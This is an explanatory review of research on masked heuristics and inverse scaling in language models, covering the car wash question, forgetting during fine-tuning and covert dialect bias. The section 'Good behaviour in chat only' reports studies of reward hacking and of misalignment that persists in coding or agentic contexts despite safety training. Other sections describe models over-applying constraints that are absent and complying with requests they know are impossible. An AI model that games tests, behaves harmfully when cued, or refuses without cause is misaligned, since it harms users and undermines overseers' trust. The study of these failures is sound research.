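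Su and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity, or how improbable a text is under the model, on two kinds of answer: correct ones, and ones that the largest model had given when distracted. They divided the perplexity of the distracted answers by that of the correct ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. The ratio fell from 2.24 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.30 at 32 billion. They concluded that larger models follow the notes more naturally. But the distracted answers came from another Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the larger Qwen3 models may simply have been better at predicting text from a related model.

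Further training on 2,000 similar tasks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate by 3 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on where the instruction appeared. But the ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, so the distracted answers remained almost as plausible to the model as before. This fits masking better than removal.

Models that interpret images show many smaller reversals. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on standard tests, with reasoning turned off. They divided the tests by question type and found that a smaller model beat a larger one from its own family by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. On jigsaw puzzles, for instance, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.0% and one with 30 billion scored 60.0%.

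Many of these cases could be chance, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant even before correction for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that some reversals are real, because 13 types of question caused them in at least three of the four families. In 87% of the affected curves, accuracy went up and down with size rather than falling steadily. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and how they process images, so a reversal needn't come from a heuristic that grows with size.

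Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, identified a more specific heuristic, the assumption that accelerating growth will continue. They gave models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of forecasts, from a low estimate to a high one. Each epidemic later peaked and declined. Models that did better on general benchmarks made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. More capable models were better at detecting the accelerating trend, so their high estimates rose with it and ended up much further from the truth. When the numbers grew linearly before falling, the correlation was +0.61.

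Continuing the trend is a reasonable guess for someone who sees only the numbers, but it will score badly on a test where all growth ends. Merrill and colleagues therefore also used 1,339 seasons of measles in American states, without selecting for how the outbreaks ended. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). In Meta's Llama 3.1, both larger size and later training to follow instructions worsened forecasts of simulated epidemics.

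How researchers score forecasts can hide the problem. If the question is only whether cases will exceed 500, estimates of 1,000 and 1,000,000 can imply the same answer, even though one is far more wrong. In forecasts for a simulated strategy game, higher capability was associated with better scores on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse scores on questions about amounts (−0.42) at long range.

Telling models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When the prompt named the country and the starting date of a COVID-19 outbreak, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. For episodes of hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers to direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize" after a currency reform. Its forecast still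 followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

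## The car wash question

On many of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, medium-sized models did worse than small ones. Language models showed the same pattern on puzzles like those psychologists use to mislead people. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs (200 − 40)/2 = $80, but the tempting answer is 200 − 40 = $160.

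### Reflection puzzles

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people on 150 newly written puzzles like this one. These are the results for people and for some of the models, from older to newer:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
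| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci, version 3 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

Most of the smaller models' answers were neither correct nor the intuitive wrong answer. Nearly all their correct answers came from one type of puzzle, where the solution already appears in the question, and these models tended to repeat numbers from the question anyway. Davinci could interpret the puzzles well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and it did so more often than people.

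The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and it gave the tempting answer in 10% of cases. In those cases, written reasoning had only masked the heuristic. For the other puzzles, ChatGPT-4 may have lost the heuristic or suppressed it without writing anything down. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained these models to show whether size, data or fine-tuning made the difference.

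Two solved examples also raised davinci's accuracy from 2% to 92% on puzzles about how long several machines take to make several objects. But repeating the time given in the question always solves these puzzles, so the examples may have replaced one shortcut with another.

An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), removed the words "more than" from puzzles like the one about the rice cooker. Davinci then got every one right. Without those words, plain subtraction gives the right price, so davinci may have simply subtracted in both versions of the puzzles.

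### The question spreads

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). One chatbot, quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, said that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than walking. That would be a good reason to walk for almost any other errand, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

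In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. On the first try, 11 chose driving. Over ten tries, five chose it every time and 33 never did.

Newer and larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right, while the later and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten.

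Some right answers were given for reasons unrelated to needing the car at the wash. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten further tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

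Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. They had only two buttons and no context, so some of the other 28.5% may have clicked without thinking, much as hurried adults accept explanations they would otherwise reject.

### Gating and shifting

The distance experiment by Li and colleagues, which the first section introduced, tests whether a model says "drive" because the car has to be there. It covered seven open models and measured each one's preference as

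s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At +2.7, "walk" is about 15 times as likely as "drive", and at −2.1, "drive" is about eight times as likely as "walk". Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of these two words coming next, rather than having the models write an answer.

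They did this at 14 distances, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car is a *constraint*, a condition that any workable answer has to meet. It *gates* the decision if distance stops mattering once it applies. The score for the car wash would then be a flat line below zero, whatever happened with coffee. The constraint only *shifts* the decision if it lowers the preference for walking by a roughly fixed amount δ at every distance d:

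s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

None of the seven models had a flat line. Their scores for the car wash rose and fell with their scores for coffee, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Five of them show how the shift works:

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
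| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The car wash constraint shifted the two GPT-OSS models toward driving by about the same amount. The smaller model ended at 4.6 − 2.0 = +2.6, so it chose walking, while the larger ended at 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, so it chose driving. The larger model was right only because its whole curve was lower, meaning it had a weaker preference for walking. The constraint shifted Qwen3-4B about four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen3-4B still got the answer wrong because its preference for walking was much stronger.

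This is the subtraction described in the first section, where the preference for walking is the shortcut and the constraint is the correction. It also resembles the competition account of "goed", whereas the blocking account would be a kind of gating.

If GPT-OSS-120B's right answer depends on this balance, it should fail when the constraint has less effect. When a tyre shop replaced the car wash, the average shift was only −0.5, and the model preferred walking when the shop was 10 metres away. That example is imperfect, since a flat tyre is also a reason not to drive. But the model did badly in other tests too. It recommended driving to the car wash in only one of Wunderlich's ten tries. Li and colleagues let it write its own answers to a broader set of questions, and it got 31.7% right on those where some object has to be at the destination. The smaller GPT-OSS model got 41.7% of these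 right.

A fixed shift is only an approximate description. Two curves can be highly correlated even if one is much steeper than the other. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between coffee and the car wash was 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9. The constraint seems to have weakened the effect of distance somewhat, as well as lowering the whole curve. That would be partial gating, though the curve is still far from flat.

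A model whose curve slopes can still answer correctly. Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheap shop that could not provide the needed service, and how far someone would have to carry a large purchase. The answers still depended on these cues in the same way with and without the constraint, but the constraint shifted them so much that most of the tested models chose correctly at every value.

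Li and colleagues stress that all this evidence is behavioural, so it does not show how the models compute their answers. Some parts of the model might push the answer toward walking and others toward driving, as the subtraction suggests, but a single part that weighs the distance and the errand together could produce the same curves. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that the heuristic has not been removed, since the distance still influences an answer it should not affect. To find out whether separate parts oppose each other, researchers would have to change the model's internal states, which Li and colleagues name as the next step.

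### Selectivity and over-caution

The distance experiment requires probabilities that most commercial models don't provide, so Li and colleagues tested those models on the 100 paired questions described in the first section. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better choice in each version.

They define a model's *selectivity* as S = p_A − p_R, where p_A and p_R are how often it picks the careful option with the constraint active and removed, respectively. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Judged on the active questions alone, the model would seem to have no problem. If both versions count equally, its accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82)/2 = 91%, and it drops from first place among the ten models to fourth.

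| | Constraint active (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A when an object must be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
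| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, though the comparison somewhat favors the raters because their ratings were also used to decide which questions stayed in the test.

The last column shows that the original error persists in some models. GPT-5.4 got every active question right in the other four categories, but fewer than half of those where an object has to be at the destination. The ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

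Over-caution can hide a heuristic without correcting the reasoning behind it. A model that learns to favour the option that takes more effort whenever a question looks like a trick will stop recommending a walk to the car wash. But it will also tend to recommend driving there to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. This second shortcut would mask the first, and the change would look like progress on a test made only of trick questions.

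Li and colleagues found that attempts to fix the problem can have this effect. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. They also told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on active questions barely changed, but it chose the careful option 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint.

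Automatic grading can create the same illusion. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model the constraint from the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong.

### One model between 0% and 100%

Changes in the surrounding prompt can reverse a model's answer without changing the model. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, with 20 tries for each of six prompts:

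| What the prompt contained | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 30% |
| The role and a four-step reasoning method | 85% |
| The role, the method and the facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The four steps were to state the situation, the task, the action and the result. When the model used this method without added facts, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful tries, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Adding facts about the parked car helped much less than the method did, which suggests that the model mainly needed to state the goal before choosing.

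After Sonnet 4.5 gave wrong answers to the question alone, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected its answer 95% of the time. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the result shows that the model could use the fact once something drew attention to it.

The later study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, moved a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the opposite direction. As the first section described, the model was always right with the short reasoning prompt but mostly or always wrong when the same method was part of a long prompt for an interview-coaching product. It was also right in all of a further 100 tries with the short prompt. The study attributes these errors to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: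 Walk", then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That response came from a separate manual test, and it may not explain the main result. In the version of the long prompt where the model was always wrong, none of its 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The model apparently never reached the right reasoning, rather than reaching it too late. The study also did not move or remove the suspect instructions one at a time, so the wrong answers could instead be due to the length of the prompt or the role of a job candidate.

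Both studies show that the preference for walking survived in models that could answer perfectly. They don't show that the good prompts made the models sensitive to the constraint, because neither study included an errand where walking was the right answer. Li and colleagues' instruction to break the goal into steps resembles the four-step method but rarely improved selectivity. However, they tested different models and a much wider range of questions.

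### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure *salience bias*, because prominent details distract a model from what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and surrounded them with numbers that prompt a calculation. A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to make a plan.

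Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. These rates don't measure how often such errors happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote requests that a strong model handled well and kept the versions that made it fail.

Failures were more common on requests with more numbers, much as a shorter distance makes walking a more tempting answer. Li and colleagues saw a similar trend in their broader set of questions, where accuracy across 19 scenarios rose from 70% with a strong misleading cue to 84% with a weak one.

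Many models recognised that the request was impossible but complied anyway. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases and passed in another 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have.

The conclusion is convincing for these cases but not very surprising, since the models had already identified the problem. There is less support for it in cases where a model never mentioned the problem, because Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on those. They also found that instructions to check whether a task is feasible raised the pass rate. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that simply became more likely to reject any request would also have improved.

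*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compares the car wash error with other kinds of mistake. The test has 100 short questions in 20 categories, and eight models scored between 39.7% and 80.3%. Questions like the car wash one were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. GPT-4o got every question in this category wrong.

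Models scored highest, at 95%, on puzzles about growth, such as lily pads that double in area every day. Very similar puzzles had fooled GPT-3. Tang suggests that models have seen many classic examples in training. If so, they may have learned to solve this familiar kind of puzzle without learning to check for hidden conditions in general, which would explain why so many of them failed a new question about a car wash.

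Tang tested two models with and without extra reasoning, which raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points in each. It helped with questions about social situations but lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 points. Each category has only five questions, so a few answers can change a score that much. Still, the small overall gain fits Li and colleagues' finding that telling models to think step by step hardly changed their selectivity.

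### Models released since the question spread

A right answer to the original question is now weak evidence of sound reasoning. In one of Opper's later polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro searched the web and answered "drive", adding that AI models typically fail this test by fixating on the distance. For models that can't search, the question may have been in their training data. Li and colleagues' pairs reduce this problem, because a model that has memorised "drive" will lose points when walking is right.

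The error remained common for months after it became famous. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 chose walking and 12 driving. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, explaining that the distance was irrelevant because the car had to be there. A gated decision would require that reasoning, but this is a single answer to a famous question. Sonar had also given a reason for driving, then used it to recommend walking.

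Li and colleagues' paired results cover only models available by July 2026, and much more capable ones have come out since. Even if a newer model answered every pair correctly, the heuristic could still be masked, as the first section explained. If the constraint had become a true gate, the model would also be as confident in recommending driving at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres.

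## Behaviours trained away by fine-tuning

Developers often correct a model's unwanted answers by fine-tuning it on better ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this removes the old behaviour from a commercial model, because they don't know exactly what the model had learned before. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* by pretraining small transformers on an artificial language whose rules they knew in full.

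### Deleting rules from a grammar

Each sequence in this language starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the final sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable rules. No pair could come from two different symbols, so the researchers could work out which rules had produced any valid sequence.

Once a network had learned the whole grammar, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and continued training the network on sequences that used only the other three. This training did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules.

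Luo and colleagues first measured how often the network used deleted rules in the text it generated. The rate started at about one half and soon fell almost to zero. Rules at the bottom level, which produce neighbouring tokens, disappeared first. The time needed to suppress rules at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With k = 3, suppression at the top level (ℓ = 4) takes about 3^(3/2) ≈ 5 times as long as at the bottom (ℓ = 1). They suggest that higher-level rules are more weakly correlated with any single token, so each training step gives a weaker signal against them. They acknowledge that their derivation strictly covers only the bottom level.

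To find out whether the network still understood the deleted rules, they took a sequence and replaced one rule with a deleted rule for the same symbol. Both versions call for the same next token, so a network that understands the deleted rule should represent them in nearly the same way. They measured the similarity as

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)]

where x and x′ are the two versions, ĥ is the network's internal list of d numbers near the end of the sequence, rescaled to a common range, and E is the average over many sequences. Identical representations give q = 1.

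The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the network had stopped using the deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could also predict an allowed ending for a context written in deleted rules almost as well as is mathematically possible. It was therefore still using information about these rules. A probe alone could not have shown this.

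When Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it nearly always wrote the second half with the rules it was still supposed to use. It could still read the deleted rules but had little tendency to write them. This differs from the car wash error, which a change of prompt can bring back.

Retraining on the full grammar brought the deleted rules back. In a test with one network, the researchers started retraining when it no longer used these rules but still represented them. It relearned the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them, but the bottom level more slowly, because training first had to undo the suppression. When retraining started after the representations had gone, the network relearned only the top level faster than an untrained one.

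### Why erasure is slower than suppression

Luo and colleagues traced the two speeds to two kinds of change in the network's parameters. Their training method, Adam, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whether the error signal is large or small. If the changes keep going in the same direction, a parameter moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out and the parameter moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

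t ≈ D/η for a steady push

t ≈ (D/η)² for random drift

Training steadily pushed the network to stop using the deleted rules but not to erase their representations, which gradually disappeared because random variation between batches of training examples kept shifting the parameters. Tripling the learning rate should make a steady push work three times as fast and random drift nine times as fast. Across three learning rates, the time to suppress the rules matched the prediction for a steady push, and the time to lose their representations matched the prediction for random drift.

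In a further test, the researchers changed the loss to ignore wrong tokens once they became very unlikely. This ended the pressure against the deleted rules, but the rules' representations still decayed on the same schedule.

Weight decay, which removed memorised answers from the networks that learned modular addition, could speed up erasure here but was not necessary for it. With learning rate η and strength λ, weight decay pulls parameters towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. When this was shorter than the time random drift needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters slowed erasure. Stronger penalties preserved the representations for the whole run, although the network still stopped using the deleted rules. Fine-tuning methods that keep a model close to its starting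 point may therefore preserve representations that developers want to remove.

### Forgetting French

To test the idea on real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French. Its internal states still differed between coherent and scrambled French sentences until about step 100, when the difference began to shrink.

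The researchers retrained the model on both languages to test how much French it had kept. After 100 steps of training on English alone, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead, and when they paired English with Turkish, whose grammar differs from English much more than French grammar does.

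Even the slow process was fairly quick in this model. A hundred steps used about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining, so fine-tuning does not necessarily stop before erasure begins. It is also unclear how far the separation between the two timescales holds in larger models. When Luo and colleagues trained coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of formatting, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

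### Prejudice about dialect

These experiments removed whole rules or a whole language from the training text. Human-feedback training is more selective, since it rewards or penalises particular answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects racial prejudice. They tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

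Their method adapts one that linguists use with recorded voices. They gave a model a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and asked what a person who says this tends to be. They then did the same with a version in standard American English, which begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective x, they calculated

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text)]

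over n pairs of texts. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second. That pair contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a positive average means that the model associates laziness with the dialect. They also compared unpaired tweets in the two dialects, with similar results. To measure overt prejudice, they replaced the tweets with descriptions of a person as Black or white.

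The adjectives came from studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' covert associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that those studies had recorded. When the prompt named the race, the models' associations were much more positive.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Favourability is the average rating, on a scale from −2 to +2, of the five adjectives the model most strongly associates with the group. Stereotype strength measures how much more strongly the model associates the group with the stereotypes of 1933 than with other adjectives.

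| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named: favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Race named: stereotype strength | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Dialect only: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Dialect only: stereotype strength | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both changes in the overt measures were statistically significant, but neither change in the covert measures was. The comparison covers only two commercial models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

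Larger models also showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice, even though they were better at predicting text in African American English. But the largest size class contained only GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, so the effect of size in that class can't be separated from the effect of the feedback.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed both differences.

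Hofmann and colleagues describe human feedback as hiding racism that remains in the models at a deeper level, which would be masking. But they also call the covert prejudice a fundamentally different kind of bias from the overt one. If the two are separate, human feedback may have removed the overt prejudice and left the covert one untouched, in which case nothing is masked. Their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they didn't examine whether the same parts of a model produce both prejudices. In either case, a test that names the race would miss the prejudice about dialect.

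They point out that common collections of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The training may even work against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reward models, which score answers during this training, tend to mark down text in the dialect. Filters for quality and toxicity also remove much of it from pretraining text.

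### Dialect tests on newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but generally grew when the models saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect increased by about half.

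Kondapally and colleagues found that making the subject explicit did not reliably reduce the prejudice, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding. When both tweets came with dialect labels, the bias was often larger than without them. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a dialect that was already visible. A model might have learned to speak well of African Americans without learning to rate their dialect fairly.

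Kondapally and colleagues also tried to train the bias away directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits and widened for others. When it compared the two versions, a task it had not been trained on, the gap shrank for four traits and widened for eight.

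*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found weaker effects in ten open models, which it tested with adjectives that might matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were again more probable after African American English, but the average effect was only 0.18 standard deviations. Replacing the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue, also shifted the models' probabilities, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger.

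Some of the effect may come from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text. African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable as descriptions of a roommate. "Dirty" rose more, but the rise in both is hard to explain by a stereotype alone. The varieties of English that the models found hardest to predict also received the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92 across only four varieties, two of them Nigerian. Hofmann and colleagues had tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their results.

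### Good behaviour in chat only

Training can also remove a behaviour from one kind of task but not from another. In *reward hacking*, a model scores well by cheating the test, for example by getting a faulty program past its checks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to do this and had also become *misaligned*, behaving harmfully or deceptively in other situations. They then gave the models safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts.

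*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misaligned behaviour disappeared from tests that resembled those chats. But up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task such as working on code.

Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced a similar split. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions, and to 65% when the prompt resembled its coding data. Dubiński's team mixed such code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?" When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When the team asked the same models to format their answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned.

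The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to particular contexts, and that harmless examples mainly reduce the general one. A model can fit every example in a mixed training set by behaving badly with code and well in conversation. It can fit safety training that consists only of chats in the same way.

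The order of training seems to matter. GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% after mixed training. Later training on conversations therefore did much to correct behaviour in a context it never covered. However, the rate was still about ten times that without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. It is unclear why so much more misbehaviour remained in Anthropic's experiment, which used reinforcement learning and very different tests.

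In all these cases, the bad behaviour returns when the context changes, which is direct evidence that training did not remove it.

### What a surviving representation proves

A representation inside a model is weaker evidence that a behaviour is only masked, because the model may still use that representation to understand the behaviour without producing it. An assistant that writes only in English may still have to understand a quotation in French, and a model has to recognise a request for insecure code to refuse it. A probe that detected African American English inside a model would show only that the model recognised the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' evidence of prejudice is stronger because they measured which adjectives and verdicts the models favoured.

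Researchers can test whether a hidden representation still affects behaviour by looking for its influence on what the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, using concepts that they prompted a model not to mention. The title refers to a psychological experiment in which people struggled to avoid thinking of a white bear. A prompt can't remove a concept from the model, so the experiment tests only whether the concept still affects the model's wording when the model successfully avoids mentioning it.

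In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to describe an Arctic environment, and some prompts included an instruction not to mention white bears. In an early layer, probes for the white bear concept scored 0.88 on average when the prompt forbade it, 0.87 when the prompt asked for it, and 0.07 when the prompt didn't mention it. But the instruction contains the words "white bear", so a model processing it would almost certainly represent them. The score also rose when the instruction described a large white Arctic mammal without naming it, but that description conveys the same concept.

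The wording of the answers is a better test. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the concept:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Similarity to the concept | Answers that named it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Mention the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

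In matched comparisons, forbidding the concept raised similarity by 0.012 over giving no instruction. One interpretation is that the concept leaks into the model's wording. For instance, answers that avoided the term "self-harm" often discussed crisis management and psychiatric care.

The last row of the table weakens this interpretation. Telling the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, raised similarity to white bears and the other target concepts by about 0.024, twice as much as forbidding the concepts themselves. The small rise from forbidding a concept could therefore come from any instruction to avoid something. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the researchers excluded answers that named a forbidden concept but kept answers that named a target concept in the unrelated condition. However, answers named the concept almost as often with no instruction as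 with the unrelated one, so keeping them can't explain most of the 0.024 rise.

Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they did not test what the representations cause. A model may have to keep track of a forbidden concept in order to avoid it. Researchers could test this by weakening the representation while the model writes. If the model then named the concept more often, the representation would have been helping it comply. If the model instead used fewer related words, the representation would have been bringing the concept into the text.

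## Predicting failures in a larger model

A developer planning a larger model can test only smaller ones. These tests make the larger model's loss on ordinary text fairly easy to predict, because loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and computation increase. The formulas that describe this fall are called *scaling laws*. It is harder to predict how well the larger model will perform on a particular task, or what will happen to a heuristic that the smaller models still follow.

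### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Accuracy on tasks that test such an ability stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

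Predicting a larger model's performance by extending a flat curve can be badly misleading. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L digits, then

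accuracy ≈ p^L

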